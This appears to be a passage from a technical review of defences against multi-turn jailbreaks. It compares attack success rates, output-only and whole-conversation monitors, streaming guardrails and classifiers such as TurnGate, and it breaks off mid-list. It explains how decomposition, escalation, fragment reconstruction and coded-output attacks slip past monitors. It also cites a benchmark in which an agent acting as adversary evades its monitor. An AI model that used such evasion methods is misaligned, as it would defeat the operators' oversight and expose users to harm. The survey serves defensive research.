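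DecompBench also directly tests the claim that P(H | mᵢ) is near zero. Three guard models, including Llama Guard 4, classified each subtask separately and rated about 97% of them harmless. If a guard flags each subtask independently with probability 3%, it flags at least one subtask in 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17%, of six-part tasks, so a per-turn check would miss about five attacks in six. The experiment doesn't test the other half of the definition, because the guards never classified the subtasks together.

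This is much worse than the Oxford result for single-message monitors, which caught 69% to 84% of decomposition attacks with Qwen3.5 models. But the Oxford monitors read what the agent did rather than what the user asked, and their threshold allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts. DecompBench was also designed so that each part of an attack would be harmless by itself. A per-turn check will probably do worse as attackers take more care to make each part harmless.

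### Why rates from different papers aren't comparable

An attack's success rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets, who judges the result and which model is under attack. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured these effects by running five published multi-turn attacks on the same 159 harmful requests. An attack could send up to 50 messages to the model under a large budget, or up to ten under a small one, which also allowed no more than three retries per turn and no restarts. The paper also compared each attack's own automated judge with a stricter rule that required three judges to agree. The table shows success rates against GPT-5.

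| Attack | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Foot-in-the-Door has the second-highest success rate under the original conditions but the lowest under the strictest ones, almost entirely because of the stricter judge. Crescendo moves from lowest to second highest. Its success rate barely changes because it relies little on restarts and its original judge was already fairly strict.

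The model under attack matters at least as much. With the small budget and three judges, Crescendo succeeded 67.3% of the time against GPT-4o and 18.3% against GPT-5. The model's settings also matter. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the network company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) found that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by about 45 percentage points.

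Attacks in the same paper can also get very different numbers of tries. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a method that rewrites requests originally had up to 25 tries at each goal, while another method had one. A follow-up experiment gave both at most five.

So the 54.2% for Crescendo against circuit breakers and the 42.7% to 68.3% in DecompBench don't show which type of attack works better. They mostly measure whether an attack gets past the model's own training, not how often attacks would get through a monitored product. Conley and Chang, for instance, tested models without content filters, and a monitor might stop some of the attacks that succeeded.

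### Many turns or many attempts?

Multi-turn attacks often succeed where single prompts fail. Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and 7,000 multi-turn attacks. The success rate rose from 2.19% with single prompts to 11.16% with multi-turn attacks for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. One possible explanation is that long conversations are dangerous in themselves, because sustained pressure makes a model more likely to comply.

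The rival explanation is that a longer conversation gives the attacker more attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, even if the model is no weaker at the end than at the beginning. The Cisco comparison can't separate the two explanations, because a single-prompt attacker gets one try while a multi-turn attacker can respond to a refusal. It does show that extra turns don't always help the attacker. Multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than single prompts against all three of Amazon's Nova models, and for Nova Lite the success rate was about 35 points lower.

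MT-JailBench and *CoFiBreak* (2026) both show that extra attempts help attacks succeed. In *CoFiBreak*, Crescendo succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 on 10.7% of harmful requests with one attempt and on 40.9% with ten. If every request had the same 10.7% chance on each attempt, ten attempts would have succeeded on about 68%. The gap suggests that the attack is far less likely to work on some requests than on others, so extra attempts bring diminishing returns.

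A small pilot also suggests that repeated pressure doesn't make models more likely to give in. In *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), an automated attacker held 15 conversations of up to ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four attacks succeeded, three on the first message and one on the second. In the other conversations, refusals tended to become firmer by the later rounds. But the attacker was trained on single-turn examples and was not especially good at long conversations, so the pilot is better evidence about persistence than about skilled escalation.

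Other comparisons show that the number of attempts is only part of the explanation. Li and colleagues asked four models the same harmful questions in three ways: directly, with retries in slightly different words, and after a gradual approach from harmless topics. The retries and the gradual approach took a similar number of turns.

| Target model | Direct request | Repeated retries | Gradual escalation |
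|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition added between 2 and 6 points, and escalation added at least 35 more. This is strong evidence that the content of earlier turns matters, with two reservations. First, slight rewording is a weak retry, and an attacker who took a new approach each time might do better. Second, the escalation attack was Foot-in-the-Door, the method whose success rate fell most under stricter judging in MT-JailBench, so a lenient judge could account for part of the gap.

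In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept the number of turns fixed and changed the order of the preliminary questions. Attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 82% of the time when the questions grew steadily more harmful, compared with 46% when mild questions were repeated and 48% when the order was random. But repeated mild questions worked just as well as steadily more harmful ones against the two Vicuna models, and a random order worked just as well against Mistral.

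*MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one attempt per method and found that multi-turn conversations succeeded more often than single prompts with the same goals. A different system wrote the single prompts, so a difference in writing quality may explain some of the gap.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' work suggests that the content of the conversation matters more than its division into turns. When they pasted a whole Crescendo conversation, except for the final reply, into one user message, the probe gave almost the same readings and the attack generally still worked. (This isn't a practical attack, because the attacker would have to write the model's side of the conversation.)

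The evidence suggests that more attempts raise an attack's chance of success and that a well-prepared context raises it further, but there is little sign that the number of turns matters by itself. Operators therefore gain little from treating long conversations as suspicious, and would do better to look at repeated refusals and at where a conversation is heading.

Developers have begun to count attempts explicitly. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model passes a multi-turn test of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. GPT-6 Astra did better on this test than earlier OpenAI models, against attackers quite different from those in its training. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the released product. Progress varies across recent models. Anthropic described the multi-turn behaviour of Claude Opus 5 (2026) as in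 line with that of Opus 4.8.

### Which checks each attack gets past

Escalation attacks are hardest to detect for a monitor that reads only the newest user message. By the end of the attack, that message may be a few ordinary words that refer to an earlier reply and mean little without the history. A monitor that reads the model's reply has a better chance because the reply contains the forbidden material. In the Llama experiments, the probe even scored the harmful reply as more harmful when it was given less of the conversation. A classifier trained on single exchanges may therefore recognise the last step of an escalation attack more easily when it reads less of the conversation.

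In this case, how often the monitor checks matters more than how much of the conversation it sees each time. A check in the first few turns finds only harmless talk, so the monitor has to check each reply before the user receives it to block the attack.

Decomposition attacks get past any check that covers too few of the parts. Per-turn, last-turn-only and output-only checks all have this problem, since each reply can be as harmless as the request that led to it. A window of recent turns helps only if the parts are close together. The harmful tasks in the Oxford benchmark have a median of seven parts. In a harder version, Pramod and colleagues inserted an unrelated harmless request into each gap between parts with probability one half, which stretches a seven-part attack to ten requests on average. A four-turn window then covers about three of the seven parts.

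For a decomposition attack, the monitor also has to wait until enough parts have arrived to reveal the goal, and then act before the agent finishes. Pramod and colleagues use "harm window" for the period from the agent's first harmful commitment until the goal is complete. Its median length is ten messages for decomposition attacks and two for prompt injection. A monitor that reads the full history every twenty messages would check inside a ten-message window only about half the time.

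Backtracking can defeat even a check of the whole context if the application deletes messages that the user withdraws or edits. The remaining conversation then contains a series of accepted requests, with no sign of the refusals along the way. Li and colleagues make a similar point about attacks that explore several versions of a conversation at once, which a defender can only recognize as a search by linking the versions. As with the blocked messages that Strands Agents overwrites, the operator needs a separate record. If the attacker instead puts each part of the attack in a new conversation or account, as DecompBench simulates, no single history contains the whole attack.

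## What is missed when prompts and outputs are read separately?

If an operator can check only one side of a conversation, the model's reply is the natural choice. A request does no harm until the model acts on it, so any dangerous material the model supplies must appear in a reply or, for an agent, in a tool call. Checking replies also means less reading. When a user pastes in a 10,000-token document and gets back a 300-token summary, an output-only check reads only the summary.

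In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) show that a prompt poorly predicts how a model will respond. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven small open models and had another language model judge the replies. About half the prompts were labeled "malicious" in their source datasets, but at least 93% of the replies to those prompts were safe. Of the 509 prompts that got a harmful reply from at least one model, only 18 got one from all seven. The labels overstate the gap somewhat, because many mark attempts to override a model's instructions rather than requests for harmful material. Even so, a filter that rejects every suspicious prompt will mostly block exchanges that would have ended safely.

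The researchers also trained five classifiers on these exchanges and tested them with and without the replies. Without the replies, more than half of each classifier's flags were wrong. When the replies were included, the share of correct flags rose to about 60% for four classifiers and from 7% to 75% for the fifth, Llama Guard 3. This is good evidence for reading the reply with the prompt, but not for reading the reply alone, because the classifiers always had the prompt too.

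### Two ways past separate checks

Anthropic's first "Constitutional Classifiers" used one classifier to read the user's input and another to read the model's output without the input. According to Anthropic, this system cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, so separate checks can stop most attacks. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that such a system missed in further testing.

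In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters fragments of a forbidden request through harmless material, and the model puts them together. The input classifier receives every fragment, but the request only becomes readable once the model starts to answer, after the input check has finished.

In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its reply, sometimes so that it makes sense only alongside an earlier message. For example, if the operator forbids help with surprise parties, but the user and the model have agreed to call the party "the audit", a reply that schedules the audit for six o'clock and leaves Dana off the invitation looks like office administration. An output-only check can learn to read a standard text encoding, which doesn't depend on the input, but it can't learn a code that the user made up two messages ago.

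In symbols, let x be everything that came before the reply and y the reply itself. Separate classifiers flag an exchange if

f(x) ≥ a or g(y) ≥ b,

while a classifier that reads both together flags it if h(x, y) ≥ c. The reply about the audit gets the same score g(y) whether or not the company is holding a real audit. Lowering the threshold b to catch the party would therefore block the real audits too. The function h can give the two cases different scores because x is different.

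Fragments can also arrive in different turns. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes an option that fingerprints each piece of text that passes a check. At later turns, LiteLLM sends Bedrock only new or edited text. Bedrock then checks every message once, but never checks a fragment from turn 2 together with one from turn 9. LiteLLM tells operators to keep the full scan for policies that depend on earlier context.

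Disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but only 32.3% and 49% when Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks that combined fragments with disguised output. Because the drop in accuracy varies so much between attacks, the researchers expect that attackers can find others that reduce it less.

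### Anthropic's exchange classifier

To close both gaps, Cunningham and colleagues built an "exchange classifier". It first checks the user's input, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it, each time in the context of what led to it. They had the existing input classifier read the reply as well, without training it specially for this.

They then paid outside testers to attack both systems by finding a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many items on a scoring list as an answer from a model without safeguards did. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

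| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model that checks the reply | A small internal model | Claude Haiku 3.5, fine-tuned |
| Model being protected | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Test queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find those attacks | 27 hours | 100 hours |
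| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |

A classifier can look robust simply because it refuses more. To rule this out, the researchers set both systems' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the exchange classifier refused about half as often as the separate classifiers, although the two figures come from different periods and the classifiers were protecting different models.

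The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query, but the counts are small. It received about a quarter of all the queries, so if the two systems had been equally easy to break, it would have had about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities on average. It would still have had two or fewer about 25% of the time by chance. Anthropic's later two-stage systems, which also read the reply in context, had similar or lower rates. This makes it more likely that the improvement was real, although Anthropic also changed other things in those systems.

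The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of context. The exchange classifier used a larger model to check replies than the output-only classifier did, which is why it used 50% more compute, and some of the improvement may come from the larger model. The Oxford benchmark provides some evidence that context helped, since a small model given the full history did better on decomposition attacks than a much larger model given one message. A cleaner test would run the same model on replies with and without the input.

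The two systems also protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because earlier work found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. But if Claude Opus 4 was harder to jailbreak on its own, its classifier would look better than it was.

The testers were looking for strategies that worked across many questions about weapons. They weren't told to escalate gradually, and the published results don't include the number of turns the successful attacks took. The results therefore don't establish that an exchange classifier halves the success rate of Crescendo.

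Context could even make detection harder in that case, as it did for the probe that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested on Crescendo conversations. A classifier trained on long conversations rather than single exchanges might not have this weakness. Still, an operator has a reason to keep an output-only check alongside an exchange classifier, a combination that Cunningham and colleagues mention but didn't test.

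### When the check runs

A check that reads the right text can still run too late. Chat products usually stream a reply, showing it in small chunks as the model writes, so an operator has to decide whether to hold each chunk until the check finishes.

The safest arrangement is to hold back the whole reply until it passes the check, which is LiteLLM's default for Bedrock guardrails. The user sees nothing until then. At 80 tokens per second, a 160-token reply leaves the screen blank for two seconds, and a long one can leave it blank for half a minute.

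Bedrock's default "synchronous" mode is a compromise in which the guardrail holds one or more chunks, checks them and then releases them, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. In "asynchronous" mode, it releases each chunk at once and checks in the background. When it finds a violation, it blocks the chunks that follow, but the user has already seen the earlier ones. In AWS's sample response, the guardrail took 240 milliseconds to check a short input. At 80 tokens per second, a model writes about 19 more tokens in that time, enough to reveal a phone number but not much of a long set of instructions. Asynchronous mode also can't mask personal data, the kind of content a short leak exposes most completely.

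LiteLLM offers three alternatives to holding back the whole reply. It can show the reply as it arrives and scan it once at the end, which its documentation calls "detect-and-log, not prevention". It can pause the stream at regular intervals, by default every fifth chunk, to scan all the text so far. Or it can run these periodic scans in the background without pausing the stream.

The table compares these arrangements for a reply of 100 chunks.

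| When the check runs | What the user may see before a violation is caught | Chunks read |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before the reply is released | Nothing | 100 |
| Every fifth chunk, with a pause | The few chunks since the last scan | 5 + 10 + … + 100 = 1,050 |
| Every fifth chunk, in the background | Those chunks, plus any that arrive during the scan | Up to 1,050 |
| Once, after the reply has been shown | The whole reply | 100 |

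Periodic scans of a reply have the same cost problem as whole-context checks of a conversation, because each scan rereads everything before it. Bedrock charges for every scan. If each chunk has 24 characters, the full reply has 2,400, or three text units for a single scan. Twenty scans of the growing text come to 36 units, because each one rounds up separately. For a million replies and one content filter, that is $5,400, compared with $450 for scanning each full reply once. Scanning only the new chunks would be cheaper, but a harmful passage could then be split between two scans.

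Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the documentation for a similar gateway, describes the trade-off in terms of buffer size, which is the number of tokens the gateway collects before each check (50, for example). A smaller buffer stops a bad reply sooner but needs more calls to the guardrail. By default, Kong's gateway checks only the input. The gateway from MuleSoft, a company that makes software for connecting applications, checks requests and replies independently but doesn't check streamed replies. A developer who turned on streaming to make a chatbot feel faster would therefore lose the output check.

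### Can a monitor judge half a reply?

Checking during the stream is useful only if a monitor can recognise harm before the reply is finished. Mishra and colleagues found that it often can. With about the first third of a reply, their classifiers reached 85% to 95% of their full-reply score on a measure that combines precision and recall. But they tested only single exchanges, in which the opening words often show whether the model is refusing or complying. An operator who stopped checking after the first third would miss a reply that turned harmful later.

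False alarms are a bigger problem than this result suggests, because a monitor that checks a reply at every sentence has many chances to be wrong. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often guard models flagged a safe reply at any point while it streamed. On the paper's own test set, which includes the model's written reasoning as well as its answers, four guards built for finished replies flagged 27% to 59% of safe replies. A guard designed to check every token flagged about 13%.

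Yu and colleagues trained a guard, SentGuard, on partial replies and had it check after each sentence. Across five test sets, it caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. The token-by-token guard averaged about 70% and 9%. SentGuard had some advantage because one of the five sets came from the same source as its training data.

A false-alarm rate of 7.4% per reply would still be far too high for most products. If the errors were independent, a harmless twenty-turn conversation would have about a 79% chance of being interrupted at least once. The true figure would be lower in ordinary use, because these test sets are full of sensitive subjects, but an operator would need to measure it on real traffic before letting the guard block anything.

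Checking a reply sentence by sentence can add little delay. In simulations by Yu and colleagues, a typical reply had 16 chunks and each check took 36 milliseconds, so pausing for every check added 576 milliseconds. SentGuard holds back one sentence and checks it while the model writes the next. At speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, only the last check added delay, which was 36 milliseconds. A single check at the end of the reply also added 36 milliseconds, but that figure excludes the time a user waits for the first word.

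*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and checks every token before releasing it. Its monitor reads the internal activity of the model writing the reply, so it needs only about 16 million trained parameters of its own. Because the monitor needs access to that activity, it suits companies that run their own models better than those that rent one through a service like Bedrock.

### What an output-only check still catches

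An output-only check works well when the harm is in the words of the reply. It can find a banned term, a leaked phone number or plainly written dangerous instructions, however the user obtained them. It can therefore catch the last step of many escalation attacks.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on both the prompts and the replies of published jailbreaks. Four automated attacks each succeeded at least 94% of the time against Mistral-7B, a small open model. Llama Guard flagged 69% to 99% of the resulting replies and 67% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the attack. At most 13% got past both checks. For three of the four attacks, Llama Guard flagged more of the prompts than of the replies, so dropping the prompt check would have lost some detections. These attacks weren't designed to get past a filter, and an attacker who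 knew about the filter would probably do better.

An agent's operator also has to make sure that the "output" being checked includes the agent's actions. The Bedrock interface that LiteLLM uses has no category for tool calls, so by default the guardrail checks the agent's messages but not the commands it issues. An agent could write a harmless sentence to the user and delete a database in the same step. LiteLLM now has a setting that sends the name and arguments of each tool call to Bedrock as text, which requires one extra guardrail call. This setting can't be combined with the last-turn-only setting.

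A check that reads only outputs cannot catch a harmful result that the user puts together outside the chat. In the decomposition attack on the party rule, the check correctly passes the recipe, the list of rooms and the email, because the plan for the party exists only in the user's notes. If the user asked the model to combine the pieces, the plan would appear in a reply and the check could flag it. An attacker can avoid this by combining the pieces by hand, but then has to know how they fit together.

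## Does reading the whole conversation at every turn solve the problem?

Reading the whole conversation at every turn partly solves the problem. It usually catches more decomposition attacks than reading one message at a time, but it often raises an alarm well before the agent has done any harm. A monitor can also miss an attack it has read in full if its instructions tell it to look for the wrong thing.

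The fullest evidence comes from the Oxford benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, which records whether and when a monitor first raises a flag.

### How the Oxford researchers built their test

The benchmark contains 6,219 conversations between a user, an agent and the agent's tools. Of these, 2,828 are prompt injection cases. The rest are based on DecomposedHarm, an earlier dataset that supplied 582 harmful goals already split into requests and 583 ordinary multi-step tasks as harmless controls.

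DecomposedHarm contains only the user's side, so the researchers had a language model, Gemma 4 26B, write the agent's side one step at a time. Gemma also made up the result of every tool call, so the agent never actually sent an email or opened an account. The conversations average about 30 messages. A further 582 conversations have unrelated requests mixed into the attack, and in 1,644 the agent refuses partway through.

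The researchers told Gemma the attacker's goal because many of the requests are ambiguous without it. This could have left clues in the agent's replies that a monitor wouldn't find in a real attack. To check, they regenerated 50 harmful conversations without telling Gemma the goal. The AUC of a full-history monitor over the first eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881. This suggests that telling Gemma the goal didn't make the attacks much easier to detect, though Gemma could have left other clues.

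The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen are prompts for general language models, and three use guard models (Llama Guard 4 with two different policies, and Qwen3Guard). Three of the prompts matter most here. The one-message monitor rates the agent's current message. The two full-history monitors are the intent monitor, which rates the intent of the whole conversation, and the action monitor, which rates the agent's current action.

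### The harm window

To score timing, Pramod and colleagues mark both ends of the harm window in each harmful conversation. E is the first message in which the agent commits to an action that is harmful in itself, such as entering an account without permission. X is the tool call that completes the attacker's goal. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first flag t* satisfies

E ≤ t* ≤ X.

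In the benchmark's 72-message phishing example, the window runs from message 25 to message 68, a span of 44 messages compared with a median of ten for decomposition attacks. The agent wrote the email at message 14, but a flag there counts as early because the agent hadn't yet committed to sending it. A flag at message 71 counts as late.

Claude Opus 5 chose the opening points without seeing the attacker's stated goal. Its instructions excluded drafts that the agent never sent and research on public sources. It found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful decomposition conversations, and the researchers left those 105 out of the recall and timing results.

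### Higher recall, worse timing

The table shows the results for decomposition attacks with Gemma 4 as the monitor. All percentages are shares of the harmful conversations. The first two columns of figures use the best threshold for each measure that flags at most 10% of harmless conversations. The last three use one threshold per monitor, which the researchers fixed beforehand using a separate set of harmless conversations.

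| Monitor | Recall | In window, best threshold | In window, fixed threshold | Early, fixed threshold | Late, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-message | 78.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% | 43.5% | 1.4% |
| Intent, full history | 95.6% | 16.6% | 3.8% | 88.8% | 1.1% |
| Action, full history | 94.3% | 43.3% | 21.4% | 74.0% | 0.6% |
| Quotations from the history | 93.2% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 52.0% | 1.9% |

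Reading the full history raises recall from 78% to about 95%. The intent monitor had a higher AUC than the one-message monitor on all nine models that ran both, so the gain in AUC is not limited to Gemma. But the intent monitor's first flag falls inside the harm window in only 17% of harmful conversations, half the one-message monitor's share. Asking about the agent's current action instead raises that share to 43%.

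Those timing figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same conversations they used for scoring, whereas an operator has to set a threshold before the attacks arrive. With fixed thresholds, the action monitor's share falls to 21%, below the one-message monitor's 33%. In that comparison, the action monitor also exceeded its false-alarm limit, flagging 13% of harmless conversations. On Qwen3.6 27B, the action monitor stayed slightly ahead, with 40% against 36%. There is strong evidence that reading the full history improves detection, but the evidence that it improves timing depends on the model and on how the operator sets the threshold.

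The two-call monitor in the last row, which scores only quotations from the history, had the best timing on Gemma under both methods, with nearly the same recall as the full-history monitors.

Prompt injection is easier to time because the window is usually only two messages long, and the action monitor's first flag fell inside it in 95% of cases. The intent monitor failed because the harmless controls also contain the planted instruction, though the agent ignores it. The monitor gave 63% of those controls the highest possible score, so no threshold could separate them from the attacks.

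### When an early flag is useful

Late flags are rare for every monitor in the table. Nearly all mistimed flags are early, and many of them would help an operator.

Some flags count as early only because the window can open only on an agent message. The intent monitor also scores user messages, and it often flags the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment. That flag falls outside the window, although it would have stopped the agent in time. When Pramod and colleagues counted only scores on agent messages, the intent monitor's share inside the window rose from 17% to 41%, close to the action monitor's 43%.

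Other early flags mark preparatory steps. The researchers examined 21 of them, seven from each of three monitors. Eighteen were on steps such as drafting a phishing message or building a profile of a private person, which the labelling rules deliberately place before the window. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late. The remaining flag was on the agent reading its own operator's mailbox, which was unrelated to any harm.

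Allowing flags up to four messages before the window raised the shares for the monitors in the table to between 44% and 63%. Allowing them up to sixteen messages before it raised the shares to between 70% and 86%.

The usefulness of an early flag depends on what the monitor has found by then and how the operator responds. In the 72-message example, a reviewer alerted at message 14 would find a finished phishing email and could stop the agent before anyone received it. A flag at message 1, where the agent has only offered to look up public information about a company, would give the reviewer nothing to act on. The benchmark scores both flags as early. An operator could respond to early flags by watching more closely, and block the agent only when it commits to something harmful.

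Blocking users at the preparation stage is riskier than the 10% false-alarm limit implies. The harmless controls are ordinary multi-step tasks, unlike most requests from real users who resemble attackers. A company's security team might draft a fake phishing email to train its staff. A monitor that flags phishing drafts would flag that team too, and if it rereads the history, it might keep flagging all their later requests, as in the banana example.

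### Mixed-in requests and refusals

The benchmark's harder version mixes harmless requests among the parts of an attack, which lengthens the average conversation from 30 messages to 42. Recall fell for every Gemma monitor, but by only 1 to 5 percentage points. The share of first flags inside the window changed by −5 to +3 points.

This is encouraging for whole-context checks, but the dilution is mild, since the parts of a typical attack still make up about 70% of the user's requests. The experiment doesn't show what happens when seven parts are scattered over a hundred requests.

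The conversations with refusals are harder for the monitors. Pramod and colleagues took 548 harmful conversations, cut each one just before the agent's first harmful step, and had Gemma write a refusal there. The agent never does anything harmful in these versions, so the researchers count any flag as a false alarm. On most models, monitors that judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations, although their thresholds allowed for a false-alarm rate of 10%. With Gemma, the one-message monitor flagged 28% and the action monitor flagged 47%.

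The intent monitor flagged 82% to 99% on nine of the ten models that ran it. On most models, it scored the refusal itself between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10. The refusal names the suspected harm, such as fraud, and a monitor rating the user's intent treats this as confirmation.

For the action monitor, this is the early-flag problem again. Its flags came before the refusal, when the text was still identical to the harmful conversation, so nothing in the text could show that the agent was about to refuse. Whether such a flag is an error depends on the operator's purpose. It takes up a reviewer's time and prevents no harm, because the agent refuses anyway, but the user did ask for help with a harmful goal, and an operator looking for abusive accounts would want to know that. The exact rates are also uncertain, because the researchers placed these refusals using an earlier set of labels. When they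 relabelled the conversations, the point where harm begins moved in more than half of them.

### Synthetic conversations and a missing attacker

The timing results depend on which message a language model labelled as the start of harm. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled 40 of the same conversations, and its label matched the first model's in 27. Most of the disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all. A different labeller could therefore change the timing shares noticeably, but recall depends much less on exactly where harm begins.

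One model wrote every agent message and tool result, and real tools return messier text. The attacks were also fixed, so no attacker adapted them to the monitor's verdicts. In a small extra experiment, Gemma rewrote conversations that a monitor had already caught, to disguise the attacks. It could reword the agent's commentary and the planted instructions, but it couldn't change the agent's actions. With five tries at each of 40 conversations per type of attack, it got at most five of the 40 past a monitor.

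That is a weak attacker, as Pramod and colleagues acknowledge. They contrast it with SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks designed to evade monitors. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a Claude Opus 4.6 monitor missed 20 of them in all ten trials. In that test the agent itself was the adversary and could choose its actions to fit its cover story, whereas a malicious user can't fully control the agent's actions.

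### TurnGate: blocking the reply that completes the harm

A chatbot that only gives information has no harmful tool call to mark the start of a harm window. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, look instead for the reply that gives the user the last piece needed. Let xₜ be the conversation up to turn t, including the reply that the model has written but the user hasn't yet received. Suff(xₜ, g) is 1 if this information is enough for a capable person to achieve the harmful goal g, and 0 otherwise. The turn to block is

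c = min{ t : Suff(xₜ, g) = 1 }.

If the conversation never becomes sufficient, c is infinite and the monitor should let everything through.

In the surprise-party example, a cake recipe and a list of free rooms aren't enough for a plan. The invitation to everyone except Dana completes it in the third turn, so c = 3. If the model had answered the third request with general advice about writing invitations, the plan would still be incomplete. The turn that completes the plan therefore depends on the model's replies, and a monitor that reads only the user's messages can't always identify it.

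Shen and colleagues built their monitor, TurnGate, from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. At each turn it reads the full history and the reply waiting to be sent, then outputs one token that means pass or block. It isn't given the user's goal and has to infer it from the conversation.

An attack program generated the conversations used to train and test TurnGate. It works towards a harmful goal by asking innocent-looking questions, and backs up to try another route when it makes no progress. After each reply, a judge model decided whether the conversation had achieved the goal yet, and the first turn at which it had became the label c. The same program also held conversations about harmless goals with similar vocabulary, such as the sociology of drug trafficking. This produced 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. The test conversations come from 15%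 of the goals, about 60 harmful and 60 harmless, which were excluded from training.

| Monitor | Reads | Blocked at the right turn | Blocked early | Missed | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | History and waiting reply | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-4B without training | History and waiting reply | 12.4% | 16.8% | 70.8% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-4B trained without turn labels | History and waiting reply | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 39.1% |
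| GPT-5.2, rating the latest exchange | History and waiting reply | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2, rating the requests together | User messages only | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | History and waiting reply | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

TurnGate stopped about 82% of the attacks before the user got the last piece, though half of those blocks came too early. It did far better than the same small model without training, which read the same text.

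Sending the full history to a monitor does little if the monitor still judges each exchange by itself. One GPT-5.2 monitor had the entire conversation but missed 79% of attacks, because it was prompted to judge whether the current exchange produced harmful content. The other GPT-5.2 monitor had only the user's messages but rated what the requests could achieve together. It missed 41% of attacks and blocked twice as many harmless conversations as the first.

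Llama Guard 3 missed almost every attack in this test, whereas Llama Guard 4, also reading the full history, caught 83% of decomposition attacks in the Oxford benchmark. Besides using different versions, the two tests set different thresholds. Pramod and colleagues lowered Llama Guard's threshold until it flagged up to 10% of harmless conversations, while Shen and colleagues used its ordinary "safe" or "unsafe" verdict, which blocked only 0.2%. The Oxford agents also took openly harmful actions, such as logging in with stolen passwords, while the chatbots in this test only supplied information.

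TurnGate was trained first on labelled examples, then with rewards that favoured blocking at exactly the right turn and penalised early blocks, misses and false alarms. The second stage cut misses from 38% to 18%. About a third of that reduction came from correctly timed blocks and the rest from early ones. The second stage therefore made TurnGate quicker to block, much as a lower threshold would, although it blocked hardly any more harmless conversations.

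Seventeen percent is far too many harmless conversations for a public service to block. The harmless test conversations were deliberately similar to the attacks, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be much lower, but Shen and colleagues didn't measure it. The rate also varied with the subject. A version trained only on chemistry blocked 3% of harmless chemistry conversations and missed 12% of chemistry attacks. When they tested the same version on cybersecurity, it blocked 14% of harmless conversations and missed 50% of attacks.

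Unlike the Oxford benchmark, this study included a live attacker, a program that talked to a model protected by TurnGate and changed its approach after each block. With one round, which allows five attempts, it succeeded on 26% of goals. With five rounds, it succeeded on nearly 68%. The other defences did worse. The success of persistent attacks is another reason for operators to count blocked attempts.

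TurnGate also has to wait for the complete reply, so it can't be combined with ordinary streaming. The researchers acknowledge that choosing the right turn is partly a matter of judgement, because someone who already knows part of the answer needs fewer pieces.

### TrajSafe: choosing a milder response

A monitor that can only pass or block pays heavily for each early mistake. TrajSafe, which Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, introduced, has more options. It reads the conversation and the user's new message before the chat model replies. It can then do nothing, or it can write an instruction to the chat model:

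- engage normally, perhaps with a mild safety note,
- probe what the user is trying to do,
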